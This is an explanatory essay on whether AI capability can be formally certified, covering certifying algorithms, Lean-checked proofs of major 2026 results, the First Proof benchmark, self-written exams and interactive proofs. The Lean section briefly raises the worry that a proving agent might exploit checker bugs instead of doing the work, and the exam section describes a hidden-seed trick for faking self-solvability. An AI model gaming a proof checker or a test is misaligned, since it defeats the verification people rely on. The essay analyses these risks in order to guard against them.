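# Formal certificates of general AI capability and whether they can exist for open-ended tasks

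## What a capability certificate claims

A capability certificate is evidence that lets someone confirm an AI system's abilities without trusting whoever claims them. It might be a mathematical proof, a calculation that anyone can repeat, or the record of a test whose rules both sides agreed on beforehand. The idea comes from computer science, where some programs have long supplied a proof along with each answer. Certificates matter for AI because developers, customers and regulators have to decide how much to rely on systems whose inner workings they mostly cannot understand.

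Benchmark scores, the usual evidence of capability, work well for telling researchers whether they are heading in the right direction. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes such scores from those that justify releasing a system to the public. Certificates that justify release exist in a few regulated fields, such as aviation and medical devices, but Koyejo finds no general, reusable one for open-ended work.

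Two requests to the same system show where the difficulty lies. One asks it to factor a 300-digit number, the product of two large primes. The other asks for a sound plan to reform a failing hospital. If the system answers the first with a pair of numbers, anyone can multiply them and compare the product with the original. The multiplication takes a computer a fraction of a second, and its result does not depend on who found the numbers or how. (A careful checker would also confirm that both are prime, and fast tests exist for that.)

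The hospital plan has no check equivalent to multiplication. An accountant can add up its budget and a lawyer can look for breaches of employment law, but a plan can pass both checks and still fail because half the nurses resign. Two good plans may have almost nothing in common. The hospital could test the plan by adopting it and waiting five years, but that would cost far more than writing it, and nobody would know how the hospital would have done under a different plan.

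### Certificates, provers and verifiers

From here on, a certificate means evidence that a verifier can check with less effort than redoing the work, and that would be hard to produce if the claim were false. The prover makes the claim and offers the evidence, and the verifier checks the evidence.

Factoring has both properties to an extreme degree. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and said it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. Lu said almost nothing about the method beyond a remark, perhaps a joke, about pencil and paper. Confirming the result took one division and did not require knowing the method, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out. The search had used about 4,900 GPU-days, equivalent to 4,900 graphics processors running for a day.

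Anyone can do the same check on a larger number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, presents two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit challenge number, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The factors begin 6366 and 6472, so their product begins 412, as RSA-896 does, and the last nine digits also match. A full check compares all 270 digits. A single wrong digit in either factor would change the product and invalidate the claim, but the failed multiplication alone would not show whether the factor was miscopied or the factorisation was wrong. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of programs that justify their own output, similarly attributes an invalid certificate to either an error in the program or a mistake in forming the certificate.

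Often the prover has to supply extra information so that the verifier can check its answer quickly. The survey's example is sorting. Suppose a program receives the list 30, 10, 20 and returns 10, 20, 30. A verifier can see in one pass that the output is in order, but confirming that it holds exactly the same numbers as the input is about as hard as sorting the list again. So the program also reports each number's position in the input, here 2, 3, 1. The verifier looks up each position, compares the numbers, and makes sure that no position appears twice. Without that last step, a faulty program could return 10, 10, 10 with positions 2, 2, 2 and pass. The whole check takes time proportional to the length of the list, whatever sorting method the program used.

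When a program supplies certificates, users can rely on a simple checker instead of trusting the complicated program itself. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, by Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt, illustrates the benefit with an example from LEDA, a widely used software library. A LEDA routine for testing whether a network can be drawn flat without crossing lines contained an error that nobody found through years of intensive use. Only the checker needs careful examination, and it is often small enough for someone to prove it correct.

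A checking procedure is complete if a prover with a true claim and the right evidence can get the verifier to accept it. It is sound if the verifier never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a small stated probability, however clever or dishonest the prover is. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

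When a verifier makes random choices, a small chance of error usually remains, and repetition can shrink it. Suppose a false claim passes each round with probability at most 1/3. If the verifier runs ten independent rounds and accepts only when all ten succeed, it accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. This rule also lowers completeness, the probability of accepting a true claim. A prover with a true claim who passes each round 90% of the time passes all ten only about 35% of the time.

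### One answer or a whole system

The certificates discussed so far are answer certificates, which show that one particular answer is correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes such a certificate as evidence that a particular output has not been compromised by a bug, so each output needs its own certificate.

A system certificate makes a larger claim, that a system performs at a stated level on a stated class of tasks. Certifying an answer does not by itself certify the system that produced it. Lu's 130 digits settle a fact about RSA-260, but they do not show that the same software would factor another number of that size, or even that software rather than a person found them, which was unclear when the digits appeared. Likewise, in machine-checked mathematics, a correct answer does not establish that the solver is capable.

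The gap hardly matters to a user who checks every answer, since they can discard an erratic system's failures. It matters to a hospital that wants to hand over scheduling for the next three years, because the hospital has to commit before it sees the results.

### The parts of a capability claim

A capability claim must specify the system, the class of tasks, the task distribution (the probability of drawing each task from the class), the scoring rule and the resources allowed before it can be certified. Changing any of these produces a different claim. "The system can fix software bugs" is too vague to certify. A certificate could instead claim, for example, that a certain coding system fixes at least 80% of bugs drawn at random from the closed reports of 500 named Python projects, where the system gets one 30-minute attempt at each bug and a fix counts if the project's tests pass.

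| Part | In the example | A change that makes it another claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | One fixed model with a tool for running code | The same model without the tool |
| Tasks | Bugs in 500 named Python projects | Bugs in the software of medical devices |
| Distribution | Every closed report equally likely | Reports weighted by the hours engineers spent on them |
| Scoring | The project's tests pass | A maintainer would accept the change |
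| Resources | One attempt of 30 minutes | Ten such attempts, with the best one kept |

The distribution is the easiest part to overlook. If four in five reports are easy and one in five is hard, and the system fixes 95% of the easy bugs and 20% of the hard ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, and the claim just holds. If weighting the reports by engineers' hours instead gives the hard bugs four-fifths of the weight, the same system scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.35.

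More resources can move the score just as far in the other direction. If each attempt at a hard bug independently has a one-in-five chance of success, then at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%, and the overall score on the original distribution rises to about 98%. If instead the system always fixes the same fifth of the hard bugs and the same 95% of the easy ones, its score after ten attempts is still 80%. Both systems score 80% on a single attempt, so that score does not distinguish them. Keeping the best attempt also requires a way to recognise it. Tests provide one for bug fixes, but there is no comparably easy way to choose among ten versions of a hospital plan.

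Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) give the general form of this arithmetic in *On the Measure of a Model*. They take a set of tasks, possibly infinite, with a probability measure *Q* over it, and a function *f* that gives a model's performance on each task *t* as a number from 0 to 1. A model's generality is its expected performance, which for a discrete set of tasks is the sum of *Q*(*t*) × *f*(*t*). They contrast this with a score on a fixed benchmark, which covers only a chosen subset of tasks and relies on that subset staying representative.

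This is a usable definition of general capability, meaning competence over a broad class of tasks that includes tasks not used in testing. One weakness is that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues point this out and also want to know how success declines as tasks get harder. A more basic problem is that the definition takes *Q* as given, and nobody has written *Q* down for a general assistant.

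A claim that names only the model also leaves part of the "system" unspecified. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it. They treat the observed result on a question as the underlying capability on that question plus random noise and three systematic effects: the phrasing, settings such as how much randomness the model uses when it picks words, and the context, including the developer's standing instructions to the model. Asking more questions under the same conditions does not average out the systematic effects, and most benchmarks try only one phrasing of each question.

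A benchmark's name conveys much less than this. Koyejo notes that the word "benchmark" covers a task distribution, a scoring rule, a public comparison and sometimes a threshold for a decision, and that people argue past one another because they have different items in mind. A capability certificate is about a model's level of performance, which can change on a new test set even when the ranking of models holds. When researchers built fresh test sets for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points while the order of the models barely changed.

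### Two senses of "open-ended"

People call tasks open-ended for two reasons, and each blocks certification in its own way.

In one sense, "open-ended" describes a single task. Such a task has many acceptable results and no mechanical rule that recognises all and only those results. Having many acceptable results does not by itself prevent mechanical checking. A logical formula may be true under millions of assignments of true and false to its variables, yet a computer can check any one of them by substituting the values. The hospital plan is open-ended because no mechanical rule recognises all and only the acceptable plans. Partial rules exist, such as checking the budget's total, but a bad plan can satisfy them all, and a strict enough set will reject good plans that its designers did not foresee.

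Where there is no rule for checking work mechanically, a person or a model has to judge it. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* welcomes a research collaboration called CRUX, which tests systems on real-world work where success "cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded". It gives the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as an early example. The official judges graded the AI systems' written solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants', so the test could draw on decades of marking practice, and hospital reform has no comparable tradition.

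In the other sense, a range of tasks is open-ended because nobody can list all the tasks in advance. The difficulty is more practical than mathematical. Given an enormous amount of time, a computer could print every possible request of up to a thousand characters, but the list would not show which requests people will make next year, how often they will make them, or what would count as a good response to each. Without that information there is no task distribution, and a capability claim is missing one of its parts.

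Either obstacle can occur without the other. A set of ten poems to write is a fixed list, but there is no checker for any of them. When the task is proving theorems in a formal language, a program can check each proof completely, but the supply of theorems is endless. A better judge would help with the poems but wouldn't make the list of theorems finite. A general assistant faces both problems, because it has to write hospital plans along with whatever else its users think of.

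### Presence and absence

Evidence can also prove a capability more easily than it can rule one out. A single success proves that a system can do a task, because the claim is only that some way of getting it to do the task exists within the stated resources. Proving that the system cannot do the task requires showing that every such way fails. When the possible ways are endless, no finite number of failures is enough, because the next prompt or tool might work.

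*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* repeats Edsger Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can show that software has bugs but never that it has none. A single capability test can refute either the claim that a system always succeeds or the claim that it never does, depending on the result.

A certificate that a system can do something must be hard to produce if the claim is false, so a success that could easily be luck is weak evidence. One right answer to a question with four options shows little, since a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. One correct factor of a 260-digit challenge number is much stronger evidence, because no one guesses 130 digits by chance. Even a success that owes nothing to luck proves only that the system can succeed, and is little evidence of how often it will.

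Failures also provide some evidence about capability, but less than people tend to assume. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average will fail a thousand times in a row with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An evaluator who saw that run could reasonably conclude that success is rare under those conditions, but could infer little about the same model with a better prompt, ten times the computing power or a search tool, because each of these changes the system or its resources.

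It is sometimes possible to prove that something does not exist. A formula with no satisfying assignment can have a proof of that fact, and many of the programs that search for assignments produce one. Such a proof reasons about all the assignments together instead of trying each one, though it is not guaranteed to be short. It is possible because the formula and the set of assignments to rule out are both fully specified mathematical objects. The claim "This model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen" does not, as stated, fully specify either the object or the things to rule out, yet it is the sort of claim that regulators most want certified. Demonstrated successes can show that a system is useful, but a safety case based on what the system cannot do needs support other than a long list of failed attempts.

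## Machine-checked answers and what they show about the solver

A proof that a formula has no satisfying assignment is one of many kinds of answer certificate. Mathematicians can write almost any theorem and its proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems with proofs in this form, so anyone with a computer can confirm the answers. It is harder to tell how much we can learn from the answers about the systems that found them.

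### How a proof checker works

A proof checker takes a formal statement and a proof, and accepts or rejects the pair. Most of the 2026 results use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In Lean a statement is a type, much as "integer" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold" is a small function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. If the function returns the two proofs in their original order, the types differ and Lean rejects it. A deep theorem has the same kind of proof, but far longer, and most of its steps refer to theorems that Lean has already checked, many of them from Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics.

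Every Lean proof has to pass a small checking program called the kernel, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. As with other certificates, nobody has to trust the software that found the proof, and checking is fast even when the proof is enormous. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

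### What remains to be trusted

The kernel is small, but it can still have bugs. Breitner describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unasked. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. A public comparison now covers 36 checkers, and Breitner has written one, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

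A proof also depends on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, and a single command lists those behind any theorem. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why this check matters. The company found a text-handling function in Lean that returned an empty string according to its logical definition but a non-empty one when run as compiled code. Lean could combine these results to conclude that the two strings were equal, a contradiction from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had made no error. The bogus proof relied on an extra axiom, in effect an assumption that the compiler is correct, and the command listed it. Sutherland checked the Riemann proof with one of the affected versions of Lean, but that proof uses only the three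 standard axioms, so it cannot depend on this flaw.

The largest remaining risk is that the formal statement does not mean what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that for every whole number *n* above 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. If someone typed "for some *n*" instead of "for every *n*", Lean would accept a proof of the *n* = 4 case alone, which Fermat found in the seventeenth century. That proof would be valid, but it would not establish the full theorem.

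People can reduce this risk by reusing a statement that experts have examined. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis vetted by specialists in Lean and number theory, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

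### Four results from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, all running at once, reached the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

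A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every such operator maps some line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where vectors are infinite lists of numbers that still have lengths and angles. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on such a space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and that Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and worked with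 Claude on the writing.

Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper's, and it lists differences between the two versions, such as a factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) filled part of this gap. The auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three checkers and unfolded the definitions to confirm that the statement really concerns Hilbert spaces. (For the broader class of Banach spaces, mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s.)

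The auditors also deleted the condition "closed" from the Lean statement, and Lean correctly rejected the proof. Without that condition the theorem would be false, because every operator has an invariant subspace if the subspace need not be closed. To construct one for an operator *T*, take any nonzero vector *v* and form all finite combinations of *v*, *Tv*, *T*²*v* and so on. *T* maps this collection into itself, and the collection has too few dimensions to fill the whole space.

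The other two results are formalisations of theorems that people had already proved. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a version in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic says it contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, which formalised the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Staff at Axiom directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

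The formalisations are evidence of a different ability from the two new proofs. They show that a team of agents can complete a very long, exact piece of work when it has a known argument to follow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics itself from Claude's version, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The classification project needed somewhat more than translation. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* reports a problem in a published argument that the new proof avoids by another route. Lean's acceptance of the proof does not show whether an agent or a staff mathematician found that route.

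### What the proofs leave out

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states its conjecture about AI capability as a template, in which some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate and at some level of quality. A machine-checked proof establishes that one result is correct, but it fills in hardly any of the template's blanks.

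A machine-checked proof omits, among other things, how many problems the system attempted. Suppose a company runs its system on 200 open problems, and the system has an independent 1% chance of solving each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the company will get two proofs on average. Two such proofs would look the same as those from a system that tried two problems and solved both. The same problem arises with a model trained to prove every answer it gives, if nobody counts the questions it fails on.

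Companies do sometimes report their failures. Anthropic wrote that an earlier attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis failed, but raised the share of relevant zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude's first attempts at formalising Fermat's Last Theorem also failed, because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after the team moved them to a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which, so Claude and the platform together produced the proof.

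Compute varies just as much. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models write. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public prices of its model GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. OpenAI's real cost may differ because it used a stronger internal model. Anthropic's researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days on three personal subscriptions.

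People also steered the agents. OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. About 100 agents first solved an easier problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and later passed the most useful ideas from each group to the rest. They also swapped in a better-trained version of the model partway through. The proof is just as correct, but "10,000 agents solved it in 88 hours" leaves out a good deal of research management. The Fermat team intervened less. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line goal.

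#### Prior ideas and the credit dispute

New proofs usually build on old ones. In its invariant subspace proof, for example, Claude credits an OpenAI construction from October, which it read on 5 November, nine days before finishing the proof.

The Navier–Stokes result relied more on other people's work, and part of that reliance is disputed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a method that stacks infinitely many well-behaved flows so that together they blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that their version needed an outside force that was not smooth, while the prize problem requires a smooth one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been pursuing the same approach for about a year, using AI models from several companies. By August they had a proof for the Euler equations with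 an outside force. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that it later traced to this work.

Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with the company's tools. OpenAI denies seeing any of that work before it became public. In its announcement, the company said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts to OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

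The answer matters for any claim about capability. If the agents had only the published papers, they overcame the last obstacle in a public method, which several experts had been trying to do. The achievement would be smaller if details of a private, half-finished solution had reached the model, but the Lean proof would be the same in both cases.

#### How the problem was chosen

OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, then concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the Euler result made it look the most promising. This approach was sensible for research but is a poor measure of ability, since the system's own early success determined which problem received most of the effort. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this problem by collecting conjectures that human mathematicians have published and testing models on a random sample, which is needed to estimate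 a success rate.

### First Proof

A group of mathematicians designed the First Proof project to control several of these factors at once, partly in reaction to AI companies' announcements, which were hard for outsiders to assess. One proof from Axiom, for instance, turned out to be an existing result that a literature search had found, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. For the first round, in February 2026, 11 mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but whose proofs they had not published. They posted the answers in encrypted form and gave everyone a week to attempt the problems. The organisers did not check how much people had helped the AI systems or grade the solutions.

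In the stricter second round, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves on ten new problems. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on publicly available models. Each system received the problems once and had 24 hours, with no further human input. Expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and the organisers published the logs and costs.

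At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. One solution, in the theory of random processes, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

The problems were unpublished, so a system could not look up the proofs, and nobody could quietly discard failures because the organisers ran the tests. But four systems together solved seven of the ten problems, so seven is the most any one of them could have solved. The organisers did not limit the number of tokens. They chose the problems partly by trying them on several models first, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. The set therefore excludes problems that were already easy for AI. It also excludes problems with long proofs, since every human proof had to fit in eight pages. A score on this set does not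 carry over to whatever problem a mathematician meets next.

Keeping a proof private also doesn't guarantee that the idea behind it is new. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the proof of a similar result that the problem's author had already published. Several solutions reused wording and even labels from the published paper without citing it.

### An exam that the AI writes itself

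First Proof needs people who already know the answers, so it cannot test a system on questions that no person can answer. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes that the AI write the exam instead. To prove that it is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more intelligent than people, the AI must write an exam that human experts cannot answer, even with their usual tools. It must also have the answer key, and people must be able to verify the answers easily once they see them.

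In this form a short program can pass. It multiplies two random primes of about 309 digits each, publishes the 617-digit product and sets the task of finding the factors as the exam. No one has publicly factored a number of this kind and size, which is more than twice as long as RSA-896. The program already has the factors, and anyone can check them with one multiplication. A laptop can write the exam in about a second, because roughly one in 700 numbers of 309 digits is prime and there are fast tests for finding one. A certificate must be hard to produce when the claim is false, and this one is trivial to produce even though the exam is hard to answer.

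The two models tried in the essay also exploited the puzzle-setter's knowledge of the answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a 20-word sentence and asked people to recover it from the words' initials, its Scrabble score and the sum of its characters' numeric codes. The key gives that sum as 14,048, but the printed sentence, which starts with a capital M, adds up to 14,016, so the key fails its own check. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, then found that the first word broke the rule it gave.

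The author later required the AI to be able to solve its own exam without the key. This rules out the simple two-primes program, which cannot factor its product once the primes are deleted. But the condition is difficult to enforce. Suppose the examiner wipes the key and gives the exam to a fresh copy of the system. A dishonest developer could have stored a long secret number inside the program and made it compute the primes from that number. The fresh copy contains the same secret, so it recomputes the primes at once, while everybody else cannot factor the product. A reader of the essay suggested using either a new copy or a different AI as the solver. Only the different AI would block this trick, and only if its developer were not colluding with the first.

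The test is safer if the examiner chooses the number, but it then becomes an ordinary challenge with a checkable answer, like the factoring challenges. A program that only factors numbers could pass, so passing would be little evidence of general intelligence.

An old open conjecture makes a better test question. Nobody knows the answer in advance, and decades of failed attempts are decent evidence, though not proof, that people find it hard. AI systems have already answered such questions. During the World Cup final in July 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's model Fable 5. Under this conjecture, which dates from 1939, a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. The counterexample took 216 characters, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Checking such a counterexample only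 requires computing a determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

The essay is too quick to call whatever can write and answer such a question "obviously an ASI". The answer to the Jacobian problem is certain, but the same information is missing as for the other proofs, including how many other conjectures the model had tried and how much Alpöge contributed. An exam of a few such questions certifies the answers on it, but showing that the solver is far more intelligent than people in general requires evidence from many other kinds of work.

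### Solving and understanding

Some mathematicians object to using famous problems as a test at all. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, argued that AI companies' race to solve such problems is harming mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving a problem was only ever a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal. Human mathematicians usually achieved both, because they rarely found a hard proof without learning something they could explain to others.

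Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but have yet to learn why. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof and ended up with more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). By contrast, the invariant subspace proof is short, and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation of it for human readers.

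Whether the objection weakens a capability certificate depends on the capability being claimed. A checked proof is good evidence that a system can settle conjectures, even if the proof is unreadable. It is weaker evidence that the system can do a mathematician's job, because that job includes explaining results and deciding which questions are worth asking, and Lean checks neither. First Proof's referees did comment on exposition, and found that the AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Its organisers have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether a system can come up with interesting conjectures.

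STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started asking authors for evidence that they understand their papers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission to the 2027 conference must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers learn something about the author from the video but very little about the AI, which may have written both the proof and the script. An author can also rehearse a recorded talk until it sounds fluent, and reviewers cannot interrupt to ask why a step works.

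## Interactive proofs and debate for answers a judge cannot check alone

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and decides from the replies whether to accept a claim that the verifier could not have worked out alone. Asking questions lets the verifier check claims that a fixed presentation would not settle. The prover may lie, so the verifier protects itself by asking random questions, which a dishonest prover cannot prepare replies to in advance.

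### A protocol built on coin tosses

Suppose a prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, so simple counts do not tell them apart. In each round, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles the labels on its points and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which network it came from.

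If the networks are different, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. Here it only has to check whether the copy is in one piece. If they are the same network with different labels, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. A false claim therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. A true claim passes every round, so repetition does not reduce completeness in this protocol.

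Anyone can compare six points by eye. With 50 points there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible relabellings, far too many to try, but the verifier still only has to toss a coin and shuffle the labels in each round. The verifier must keep the result of the toss secret, since a prover who saw it would pass every time.

### What interaction can verify

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. Interactive proofs cover some problems that have no known short written proof, and *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) attributes this extra power to the combination of randomness and interaction. Adi Shamir established the extent of that power with the theorem IP = PSPACE, which *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, dates to 1992.

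IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem is that the two classes are the same. Deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex is a problem in this class. On a large board, working out the answer might take longer than the age of the universe, and a written winning strategy could be impractically long. But a prover who knew the answer could convince a fast verifier through a conversation of reasonable length.

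The proof turns the computation into statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the prover sends a false polynomial and the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from a trillion possible values, the verifier will miss the error with probability at most one in ten billion. Even a single error in the computation can thus be detected at nearly every point the verifier might test.

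Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Later researchers built "doubly efficient" proofs for many practical computations, in which the prover does a feasible amount of work and the verifier does far less. These methods all need a mathematically exact description of the computation, which is harder to write for a legal contract than for a game of Hex.

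### Models trained to prove their answers

A user who knows that a model is right 90% of the time still can't tell whether a particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to answer a question and also convince a verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand for one kind of problem and prove that it is sound.

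One test problem for models that prove their answers is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 30 and 42 it is 6, and the model can prove this by supplying the numbers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must therefore also divide 6, so it can't be larger than 6. A wrong answer always fails one of these checks. For example, 12 fails because it does not divide 30, and 3 fails because adding or subtracting multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

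This proof takes a single message, but the training methods also work for longer exchanges. In transcript learning, the model imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted, including the answer and every reply. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model learns only from those of its own attempts that the verifier accepts, so it must already succeed occasionally when this training begins. A third method adds intermediate steps of the calculation to the transcripts. The model writes these steps, and a simple program removes them before the verifier sees the proof.

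Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Answer correct | Answer proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Reinforcement learning was slow. It took four million training iterations, against 100,000 for the transcripts with intermediate steps, which also worked better.

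The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every prover, including models that nobody has built yet, whereas the model's success rate is an average over a task distribution. The 96% applies to pairs drawn in a way that favours small numbers. It could be much lower for pairs drawn differently, but the verifier would still accept no wrong answers.

Rejection is much less informative than acceptance. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers, but only 1.2% of all answers were wrong. In about 97% of rejections, then, the model had output the correct divisor but failed to prove it.

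Each ability currently needs its own trained model, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge, and it also needs its own hand-written verifier.

### Learned and human verifiers

One response is to train the verifier as well as the prover. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show that a sound and complete protocol corresponds to an equilibrium of a game between prover and verifier, provided that training minimises the verifier's worst-case error. In practice, training mostly reduces average error.

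Hammond and Adam-Day tested interactive proofs on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug that typically took about seven character edits to insert. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. However, a change to the training scheme made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the original gap probably arose because that verifier had been poorly trained. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating such systems as a guarantee of safety.

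Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, have one existing model question another, with no additional training. The prover gives an answer with three to five supporting claims. The verifier challenges the weakest claim, up to a fixed number of times, and then accepts or rejects the answer. If it accepts an answer that the prover never changed, the system reports that answer as reliable.

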